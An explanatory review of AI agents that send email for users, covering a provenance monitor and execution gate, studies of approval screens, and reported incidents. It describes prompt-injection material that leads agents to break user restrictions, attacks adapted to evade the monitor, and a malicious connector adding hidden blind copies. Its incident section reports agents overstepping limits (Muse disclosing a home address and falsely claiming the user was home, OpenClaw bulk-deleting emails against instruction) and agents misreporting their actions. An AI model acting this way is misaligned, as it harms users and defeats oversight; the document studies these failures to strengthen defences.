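The monitor works from the record of the agent's calls. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor adds the ancestors of everything that went into it:

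L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources behind file z, and z₁ to zₖ are the inputs to the new file z′. If the agent copies invoice rows into a working file and builds report.csv from it, the invoices remain ancestors of report.csv whatever the agent calls it. The rule deliberately overcounts ancestors, since it includes files the agent may have read without using. A file containing only totals also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent derived a file as well as its ancestry.

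Before the agent sends a message, the monitor compares the message's likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown". In the configuration Hossain and colleagues tested, an execution gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

Two agents were tested on tasks involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half the runs contained material meant to lead the agent into breaking the user's restriction. With the gate off, the software approved everything, and the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caused an unauthorized effect in 52 of the 120 runs containing this material. With the gate on, it did so in 6. For the agent based on Qwen3-8B, the figures were 58 and 7. The gate also stopped some legitimate work. Out of 120 harmless runs, completions fell from 104 to 100 for the Llama agent and from 110 to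 106 for the Qwen agent.

The comparison favours the gate because the baseline approver says yes to every prompt. A person reading the prompts would have refused some of the harmful requests, leaving less for the gate to prevent.

A separate check, without live agents, used 120 moments when an action would break the restriction and 120 when it would not. The monitor correctly flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for 2. Since the gate also blocks unknowns, it would have stopped 113 of the 120 violations and 7 of the 120 harmless actions. The monitor flagged 38 of the 40 violations that were evident from the call itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps.

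Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. Without the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without any memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. When it no longer compared the action with the user's restriction, it caught 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15. An everyday request like "tell Dana that Tuesday works" contains no restriction, so the monitor would probably perform more like this last version unless the user had set general rules in advance.

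When parts of the log were missing, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 violations. The first agent still carried out just 8 unauthorized effects in 120 runs, because the gate blocked whatever the monitor couldn't classify. However, the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% when the log was complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing unclassified cases to the user with a note of what is missing, which would save some of the legitimate work but prompt the user more often. Attacks adapted to the monitor also lowered its detection, to 60 of 80.

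Both agents ran on 8-billion-parameter models, which are much less capable than the models behind current products. A stronger agent may follow fewer planted instructions, but it can also combine more files in more complicated ways, which would make ancestry harder to follow. The test cases came from 24 scripted templates with five variants each, so the 120 violating cases are far from independent. The speed result probably carries over better. A check needed no language model and took a median of 24 milliseconds, a delay no user would notice before a send.

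### From test accounts to a real mailbox

The Ledger's tests contained as many violations as harmless actions, but in a real mailbox nearly every email is harmless. If one email in 1,000 broke a restriction and the gate worked as well as it did in the separate check, it would probably stop the bad email and also block about 58 good ones. A user who could override the gate would soon learn that its warnings are almost always wrong.

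The records would also be less complete. A monitor that logs an agent's tool calls doesn't capture a colleague pasting raw figures into a shared spreadsheet, or the user editing a draft on their phone. An old attachment in the mailbox has no record of what it was made from. For many users, the result with incomplete records is probably the better guide.

None of these studies reports separate results for blind copies, quoted threads, group addresses, or text that a mail server adds after the connector has finished. The airline and shop tests could compare the final database with the correct one. A comparable test for email would have to inspect the message as the recipient received it, including the headers.

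Simulated users also make errors. When one agent in the Singapore and Korea test admitted that it couldn't find a booking, the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times, and the task continued with this false information. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began acting like an assistant and offered to help the agent. Developers can reduce these errors with better instructions, as Baek and colleagues did, but a simulated user's approval still doesn't show whether a person would have read the screen.

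A more realistic test could use copies of volunteers' mailboxes, a connector from an actual product, and a mail server that delivers only to test accounts. For each send, the researchers would save the preview, the tool call before and after approval, and the delivered message, and count the differences. If one send in 1,000 goes wrong, they would need about 3,000 sends for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

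## Experiments on what people notice when they approve

A complete preview protects the user only if they read it and recognise what is wrong. In the experiment closest to an email confirmation, Hossain and colleagues compared their own approval prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, with three simpler screens.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of the four screens. After two practice cases, each participant approved or refused 12 proposals from an agent, six of which broke limits the user had set. The proposals involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows with up to 12 steps. The participants made 960 decisions in all.

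The conventional prompt showed only a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The Ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the pending action, with the user's restriction at the top and the one-sentence statement of the combined effect just above the buttons. The statement never labeled an action a violation, so participants still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

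The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, which is how often participants approved proposals that broke the user's limits. A screen could lower this rate just by making people refuse everything, so Hossain and colleagues also counted approvals of benign proposals.

| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Benign proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
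| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

### From a short description to the exact arguments

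The first two rows matter most when choosing between a short summary and a preview built from the tool call. When the exact arguments were on screen, participants approved 14 fewer unsafe proposals and only 2 fewer benign ones. They also understood the proposals better and took about 7 seconds longer per decision.

Hossain and colleagues give no interval for this step. A simple calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the change in unsafe approvals between a 24-point drop and a 1-point rise. The true uncertainty is larger because each participant made six of these decisions. The arguments probably helped, but 20 people per screen are too few to be sure. The 22.5-point drop from the conventional prompt to the full log is much harder to attribute to chance.

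The benefit could be larger for emails than in these figures. In a third of the unsafe proposals, the violation was evident from the call itself, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient. In the others, it depended on earlier steps, which the arguments alone don't show. The arguments do show problems like an extra "Cc" address or an unexpected attachment. But this is only a guess, because the published results don't separate the two kinds of violation for the first two screens.

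Neither of those screens displayed the user's restriction, which may explain part of the 55%. Someone who doesn't know that the user allowed only totals has little reason to refuse a file of raw invoice rows. A real user would have written that restriction, but perhaps an hour earlier, and might not be thinking of it when asked to approve. The third row is also hard to interpret because that screen added the restriction and the log together. The restriction takes up a line or two and a log can run to pages, so it would be useful to know whether adding the restriction alone would have most of the effect.

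People still approved some obvious violations when the restriction was displayed next to the action. Of the 40 unsafe proposals where the problem was visible in the call itself, participants approved 10 with the log and 7 with the Ledger.

### What the consequence statement added

Unsafe approvals fell from 39 with the log to 29 with the Ledger. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type, workflow length, trial order, and variation among participants and scenarios, the difference was -7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -19.7 to 3.8. This result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect, or slight harm. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

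The time saving is a little more certain. Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Both screens contained the same facts, so the Ledger probably spared people some of the work of piecing the history together. Results from the longest workflows, which had 12 steps, fit this explanation. Participants approved 20 of 60 unsafe proposals with the log and 13 of 60 with the Ledger. But when a proposal was unsafe because of a dependency across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. A single statement may leave out too much of such a dependency.

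As in the tests of the Ledger's monitor, half the proposals were malicious, far more than in a real mailbox. Ledger participants also refused about 14% of the benign proposals. A user who refused one benign email in seven would soon give up on the agent or start approving more readily. Approving more readily would presumably let through more malicious emails too, so the 24.2% may be too optimistic for everyday use.

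### Clear descriptions of actions nobody requested

People can also read an accurate description and approve something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. Each prompt described the action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved.

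These participants approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40.3%). They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. That is half the median time for the shortest prompt in the Ledger study.

Approval rates varied widely with the action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Of the seven actions, the post is the closest to a message under the user's name. It's unlikely that 30 people overlooked the phone call. Many probably thought it was sensible, so the 40.3% reflects both inattention and agreement. Participants also had little to lose, because the simulation used no real accounts.

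Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions itself and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. Participants should arguably have refused those 7, which made up most of their prompts, but they approved them in 142 of 308 cases (46.1%).

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 for sending. When the agent asked them about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199 (66.8%). This figure is less comparable with the others, because it covers only people who had chosen "ask" and Yan recruited some of the group later without random assignment. Still, users who choose to review every email before it is sent may refuse few of them.

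### Faster checking and false confidence

A summary can help people check an agent's work but also make them too sure of the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. For some tasks, participants saw the agent's recorded steps and screenshots. For others, they also saw a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of what a correct answer required, with each requirement marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Each entry linked to the relevant evidence.

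Participants judged about as many answers correctly with the lists (37 of 48) as with the plain record (35 of 48). When they correctly rejected an answer, they took about 230 seconds with the lists and 271 without. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the lists and 3.64 without. The interval for this last difference only just excludes zero, as expected with so few participants.

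The list showed a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if that record was wrong. The experiment was therefore partly a test of wrong summaries, although participants were checking finished research rather than approving a pending action. False confidence rose even though participants could follow the links to the evidence and search the web. They often checked parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

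An earlier study by the same team suggests why an agent's explanation can be reassuring. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39% of the wrong answers, while those who saw requirements and assumptions recognised 65%. The tasks differed between the displays, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. Similarly, a reply may be addressed to the wrong Dana even though the prompt, "I found Dana in your contacts, read the thread and wrote a reply", describes a reasonable process.

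In the Ledger study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the Ledger than with the log (scores of 0.143 and 0.164, where zero is perfect). This may be because the Ledger's statements were correct, while some of the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes. If so, a summary's accuracy matters more than its format, but both studies are too small to establish this.

Even people who check carefully can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. A user who opens report.csv without connecting its rows with the restriction makes the same kind of mistake.

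### What people notice without a send prompt

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice that an agent is deceiving them. On HAT-Lab, a test platform built for the study, 303 participants each worked with compromised agents in three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, planning a trip and answering email. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The study did not test dialogs that ask for approval before an agent sends a message.

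Even by this generous measure, only 8.6% of the group that saw just a disclaimer at the start noticed a problem, compared with 14.1% of participants across all groups. Participants who were less confident in their ability to spot problems noticed one about as often (8.9%) as those who were more confident (8.0%).

In the email scenario, participants reviewed and answered messages while the agent sent a reply containing private information and then deleted it. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, 9.3% noticed something. In another group, 15% noticed. Their work was interrupted when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge the alert. Li and colleagues give the size of the alert group as 60 in one place and 99 in another, so the 15% probably represents between three and five people.

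The same alert had a much larger effect in other scenarios. It raised the share of people who noticed from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Judging whether an email is genuine takes more work than judging a letter, which a reader can do by looking at it. An alert about an outgoing email would therefore help more if it showed the suspicious address or sentence than if it only advised caution.

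Participants who missed the deception despite seeing alerts or repeated reminders often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them. A banner on every preview saying "AI can make mistakes, check before sending" might have a similar unwelcome effect.

These percentages can't be used to estimate the share of bad emails that people would approve, because Li and colleagues encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks and never gave them a message to accept or reject. The results are more informative about agents that send without asking. An approval prompt directs the user's attention to the message, although Yan's results show that the user may spend little time on it.

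### Habit and fatigue

Attention to prompts also tends to fade with repetition. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Approval prompts for email are likely to become familiar too, because the layout and buttons stay the same and the right answer is nearly always yes.

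A preview could mark anything unusual in the message, such as an address the user has never written to. Lieberman and Miller's Facemail (2007) instead showed the faces of an email's recipients. Users would probably notice a photograph of the wrong Dana more readily than a one-letter difference in her address. But many addresses have no photograph, and few people would look through the faces of a 41-member group.

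People who work with agents all day don't review everything closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers who spot-checked their agents' work instead of reviewing all of it, and a small study in which four engineers became less engaged as a task went on. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or pressed for time they were. The paper recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting users. Most people would consider an email to a new outside address important, but not a calendar reminder to themselves.

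People who check drafts catch some errors better than others. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-written drafts of replies to patients, of which 132 were used. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, and the discarded ones 0.69. Errors such as wrong names and other patients' data were rarer in the used drafts, but a few omissions were slightly more common. For example, failure to refer a patient for more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more frequent.

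That difference is one or two drafts, and an automated checker counted them, so it could easily be noise. It fits the idea that people notice wrong text more readily than missing text, and an incomplete preview is missing text.

Fatigue is easier to vary in simulations than in experiments, but simulations have to assume how tired people behave. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three synthetic users. They found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help could reduce users' mental effort. No design was best in every case, and they conclude that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. The results show which designs would work well if real users behaved like the synthetic ones, but not whether they do.

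One of the Janus assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. A user who agrees to copy Dana's assistant on a meeting invitation hasn't agreed to copy that assistant on an email about salaries.

### The whole message or a short statement

These results are relevant to a disagreement about what an approval screen should contain. Some want it to show the whole message, because any summary can mislead, while others want a short statement of the consequences, because people skim.

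The first side can cite the reply to Dana, where the agent's one-line summary gave the user no reason to look further. Whoever decides what a summary includes, whether the agent or the software's designer, may not know that the price in the quoted thread is confidential. The user may know, but can object only if the screen displays the thread. The full message is also what Dana will receive, so it is the fairest record of what the user approved.

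Kodathala and colleagues tested how well a full display works with an ideal reader by simulating an approver that compares the entire approval card with the one it expects. They call its performance an upper bound. With this approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time under the weakest designs they tested and 3% under the strongest. A person with 30 emails to approve can't make that comparison every time, and usually has no expected card to compare with.

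People in the Ledger study still approved a third of the unsafe proposals when they were shown the exact arguments, the restriction and the full log. The log also more than doubled the median decision time compared with the conventional prompt, and raised the average score on a workload questionnaire from 27.3 to 44.3. Users would probably read even less of the log on a phone or late in the day. Even when users can see every word of an email, they can't tell from the text where an attachment's contents came from or who belongs to a group.

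Those last two gaps are the best reason to include a statement of consequences. A user mostly wants to know what will happen if they click "Send", and the text of the email only partly shows this. "This goes to 41 people, 6 of them outside your company" can be more useful than the group's address, and takes a second to read. In the invoice case, a good statement also means the user doesn't have to connect the file with the restriction themselves.

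However, a false statement may be worse than none. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the overreliance the Ledger is meant to prevent. A user who reads "goes only to Dana" has a reason not to check the address field, which they might have checked if it had appeared without the summary.

The Ledger links claims to the recorded events, which makes them much easier to check, but users can still skip checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' lists had such links too, and participants in their earlier study didn't always look at all the screenshots supporting a claim. The Ledger study doesn't report how often participants opened the evidence. Links are probably most useful to a user who is already suspicious, or to an investigator afterwards.

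For email, the two sides are closer than they seem, because a screen can usually list all the recipients and attachments in a few lines. The choice is harder for the body, the quoted thread and the contents of files, because people may not read a full display and a summary may leave out the one sentence that matters. Showing a summary above the full text seems the natural compromise, but it could lead people to skip the full text. The Ledger comparison can't rule this out for emails, because it measured approvals of mostly short actions with correct statements, and the benefit it found was uncertain.

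### A test with wrong previews

Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, and say that future studies should vary how often violations occur. A study that did both, with mostly accurate previews and a few that misdescribed the message, would come much closer to the situation of someone approving an agent's emails.

The researchers would need to separate errors that a careful reader can see in the preview from errors that appear only in the full message. An attentive participant could notice the wrong Dana's address in a preview, but would approve an email whose summary leaves out a blind copy unless they opened the full message. For omissions, the most informative measure would be how often people open the full message when nothing in the summary looks wrong.

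When wrong previews are rare, such a study needs many participants. Suppose half the participants catch a wrong preview with one screen and 65% catch it with another. Researchers would need about 170 wrong previews per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one preview in 1,000 were wrong and each participant approved 50 emails, that would require 3,400 people per screen. The study would need only about 170 people per screen if everyone got 50 emails with a single wrong preview near the end, after the prompts had become routine. However, one in 50 is still a higher error rate than most users would tolerate from a real product.

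Participants should also have something to lose, because volunteers in a simulation face no consequences for sending a price list to the wrong customer or refusing a good email. The researchers could pay a bonus for finishing the inbox quickly, to give participants the same reason to hurry that users have at work, and deduct from it for each bad email sent.

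## Reported incidents

When an agent sends a bad message from a real account, the public usually hears about it from the user, the recipient or a security company, each of whom saw only part of what happened. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers know what was on each participant's screen.

Reports of these incidents tend not to distinguish missing approvals from misleading ones. An approval is missing if nobody asked the user about the message, and misleading if the user said yes but the message sent was not the one they thought they were approving. Adding an approval prompt would fix the first failure, but in the second the user had already been shown one.

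### A keyboard for sale in Toronto

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent, Muse, run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Muse accepted a stranger's offer for a computer keyboard and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out.

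The buyer drove for half an hour, waited, and left angry. Robb learned about the sale only afterwards, in a message from Muse. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the message, in which Muse added that it should probably stop its automatic replies from claiming he was home when it couldn't verify that. The price was 15 Canadian dollars, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, and Robb says he never agreed to it.

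When Robb first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, he chose "always allow". He assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Early headlines about Muse acting without permission were therefore only partly right.

Because this was a standing permission, there was no preview, and Robb never approved the individual messages. The case is therefore a missing approval rather than one of the four kinds of mismatch.

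Whether Robb had good reason to expect a prompt is debatable. Meta has said that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and most people would call giving a stranger their home address sensitive. But Meta's materials described Muse haggling with sellers directly, and a buyer who is coming to collect a keyboard needs an address. It is also hard to read "always allow" as a request to be asked about important actions. Still, people choose such settings while installing an app, before they have seen what it will do with them.

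If Muse had prompted Robb before sending the last message, he would very likely have stopped it, since he knew he wasn't home. Prompts before every message would have left him doing most of the haggling himself, which he wanted to avoid. A narrower rule, under which Muse asks before it accepts a price or gives out an address, would have required two taps from him in this sale.

Meta had not commented by September 28, according to The Free Press Journal. Meta later contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Muse had also apparently suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. When the Associated Press asked, Meta acknowledged the agent's error but did not comment further. That acknowledgement seems to be about the price, so it is unclear whether Meta also considers sharing the address an error or thinks the permission worked as designed.

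Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, and later disconnected it from most of his apps. Disconnecting it was safer, because a model can fail to follow an instruction typed into a chat.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was running an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces posts in which she describes repeatedly telling it from her phone to stop, then running to the computer to shut it down.

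OpenClaw sent no message in this incident, but the case is a useful contrast because Yue had explicitly asked for confirmation and did not get it. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. A confirmation step in the software that carries out deletions would not have depended on the model's memory of the conversation.

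This diagnosis is Yue's own, and she gave it tentatively. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is hard to reconcile with her explanation, because an agent that had lost the instruction could not have knowingly broken it. The agent may have taken the instruction from her question or found it again in a saved file. Agents sometimes misreport what they have done, so their admissions of fault are no more reliable than their claims of success.

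### A claimed email to the FBI

On September 20, 2026, X user Katie Miller posted screenshots from a Reddit discussion in which someone said that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without being asked. Most of the evidence for this claim is a confession attributed to ChatGPT. International Business Times UK reported in *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) that no independent evidence confirms the email was sent. Miller's post had drawn more than 8.2 million views by then.

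Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* describes the screenshots in more detail, but the newspaper could not authenticate them either, and the original Reddit post is gone. In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to admit that it searched the mailbox for FBI contacts, wrote to them, and got the word "SENT" back from Gmail. ChatGPT's reply adds, correctly, that this does not prove anyone received the email. The user complained that there was no warning and no chance to proofread. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

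The story is open to doubt because the evidence consists of screenshots, which anyone could fake, of a chatbot describing its own behaviour. Some commenters dismissed the story because they thought ChatGPT could only chat, but reviewers have sent real emails with it.

If the email did go out, the user may have chosen a permission level without prompts, or clicked "Always allow" weeks earlier. In either case, the user would not have approved this particular email, as in Robb's case. The user may also have clicked through a prompt and forgotten it. That would count as an approval, and whether it was misleading would depend on what the prompt showed. The "Sent" folder would show whether the email exists, but only OpenAI's records could show whether a prompt appeared and what it said.

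ChatGPT reportedly also promised not to send, forward or delete anything again unless told to. Changing the permission setting would protect the user better, since a promise in a chat can get lost, as Yue's instruction was.

### A hidden recipient

The clearest case of a misleading approval involves a connector named postmark-mcp. In September 2025, the software security company Koi Security reported that the connector was secretly copying its users' emails to an outsider. Someone had published it under the name of Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' software. After building up trust over 15 versions, they released one that added a blind copy to every email. Postmark responded that it had nothing to do with the connector.

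The connector added the outsider's address during delivery, so even a user who checked every field of an accurate preview would have sent the outsider a copy. Binding would not have prevented this either.

Postmark did not say in its statement how many users had approval prompts. Koi Security wrote that AI assistants used the connector hundreds of times a day, which suggests that many emails were sent without individual approval. Adding a prompt for those emails would only have produced misleading approvals, because the message shown to the user would have differed from the one sent.

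This case is better documented than the others because investigators could read the evidence in the software. Its scale is much less certain. Koi Security, which calls its own figures a guess, started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, giving about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the outsider would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) puts the connector's total downloads at 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. One company can download the same package many times, and automated systems download packages that nobody runs. The true number of copied emails may therefore be much lower.

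Postmark advised anyone who had used the connector to remove it, check their email logs, and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email. Checking the logs is the most important of these steps for detection, because a log kept by the mail service doesn't rely on what the connector reports.

### An apology from a browser agent

In November 2025, Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, described an email in which a startup founder asked whether Zoho would buy their company. NDTV quotes Vembu as saying that the founder mentioned another interested buyer "and the price they were offering". Vembu then received a second email from the founder's "browser AI agent", in which the agent apologised for disclosing confidential information and said it was at fault.

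Business Today reports that Vembu named neither the founder nor the company. It also reports that the apology went out without the founder's direct input, though it is hard to see how anyone outside the startup could know that. Vembu had only two emails as evidence, and neither could show him what had been on the founder's screen.

Those two emails have several possible explanations. The founder may have approved the full text of the first one without noticing the price, or without realising that Vembu shouldn't see it. The agent may have shown only a summary, such as "Ask Zoho about an acquisition", so the founder approved the email without seeing all of it. Or the agent may have sent it without asking anyone. The founder may also have written the first email and then blamed the agent. The founder could even have invented the rival bid to create urgency, and the apology would have made the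 bid more believable.

It is unclear whether the founder approved the apology. If they did, they chose to let software apologise to a possible buyer on their behalf. If they didn't, the agent sent a second unapproved message, which confirmed to Vembu that the information was real and confidential. An agent that has just made a mistake with an email should probably not be allowed to send a correction unless the user asks for one.

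### Mistakes people make without an agent

People also send messages that contain far more than they realise. In February 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Defence secretary John Healey told Parliament in July 2025 that the official believed the file held the names of 150 applicants. It actually contained personal information connected with 18,714. The ministry found out in August 2023, after some details appeared on Facebook.

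The official chose the file and sent it without an agent, so the official had approved the attachment but was mistaken about what it contained. Spreadsheets can contain hidden rows and sheets, and a mail program typically shows only an attachment's name and size. An agent's preview that lists only "applicants.xlsx" also omits the contents, which makes this case a close human equivalent of an incomplete preview. Software could help by showing the number of rows, including hidden ones, when it asks for approval. Someone expecting 150 rows would probably stop on seeing a count in the thousands.

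A more ordinary error is sending the right file to the wrong person. According to counts published by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, data emailed to the wrong recipient has for years been among the largest categories of breach that organisations report to it. People make this error even though most mail programs show the address line while they write. When an agent fills in the address, a full preview therefore won't eliminate wrong recipients, particularly as users pay less attention to an address they didn't type.

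These counts don't give a human error rate to compare agents with. Organisations do not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and they often don't know that a breach has happened. The regulator also has no count of the emails that went to the right person. A fair comparison would need people and agents to send the same set of emails, with someone checking every recipient.

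### What case reports leave out

News reports about agents have the same problem with denominators. The number of published cases depends on three unknown quantities:

published cases = messages sent × failure rate × share of failures that become public

Estimating the failure rate from news reports requires knowing what share of failures become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents sent 10 million messages and five failures made the news. If one message in 10,000 failed, there were 1,000 failures and one in 200 became public. If one in a million failed, there were 10 failures and half became public. The same five reports are therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100. A single well-documented case does prove that a type of failure is possible, as postmark-mcp did for connectors that add recipients.

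Outsiders can rarely see the logs, so they often can't tell what kind of failure occurred. One example is a dispute over Muse's access to messages on the Mac. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had watched his notifications, including those from Messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, answered that the feature is entirely opt-in and that users have to turn on two separate permissions. Aten said he had granted neither. The log of his permissions could probably settle the matter, but readers of the Los Angeles Times have only the two statements.

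Basic facts can change when other people retell a case. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that Yue's agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" them. The agent itself wrote to Yue that it had trashed and archived hundreds, and a user can usually recover emails from either place. All of these accounts go back to Yue's posts, so they count as one source. The same is true of the many articles about Robb and the FBI email.

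Cases also reach the public because they are dramatic or because the person involved has an audience. Robb reviews technology for a living and described himself as a guinea pig. Yue works on AI safety at a company that makes agents, and Vembu is a well-known executive. A stranger arriving at someone's door late at night is more likely to be reported than an unwanted "Cc" to a colleague, even if the unwanted "Cc" happens far more often.

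This selection also probably makes missing approvals a larger share of published cases than of actual failures. When an agent sends something without asking, the user is likely to find out eventually, and what happened is easy to explain. A user who was misled into approving a message believes they know what they sent, so they have no reason to check. If they do find out, they may blame themselves for approving it, or leave out the approval when they describe what happened. In the postmark-mcp case, a security company discovered the hidden copies, rather than the people approving the emails.

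The table gives the answers for each case, including the two that serve only as comparisons.

| Case | Who reported it | Was an approval sought? | What the user saw beforehand | What went out | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse and the keyboard, September 2026 | Robb, the user | No; he had chosen "always allow" | Nothing | An accepted offer, his home address and a false "I'm here" | Missing approval; none of the four mismatches |
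| ChatGPT and the FBI, September 2026 (unverified) | A Reddit user, through screenshots | No, according to the user | Nothing, according to the user | Allegedly an email to the FBI | Missing approval if the account is true; none of the four mismatches |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Koi Security | Unknown; it depended on each user's software | If asked, a message without the extra recipient | The email, plus a blind copy to an outsider | Misleading approval wherever a user gave one; addition during delivery |
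| The startup's email to Zoho, November 2025 | Vembu, the recipient | Unknown | Unknown | A rival's offer price, then an apology | Unknown |
| Ministry of Defence spreadsheet, February 2022 (no agent) | The UK government | Not applicable; the official sent it personally | A file the official believed held 150 names | Information connected with 18,714 applicants | Closest to an incomplete preview |
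| Yue's inbox, February 2026 (no message sent) | Yue, the user | No, although she had told the agent to wait | Nothing | Nothing; the agent trashed and archived emails | Missing approval; none of the four mismatches |
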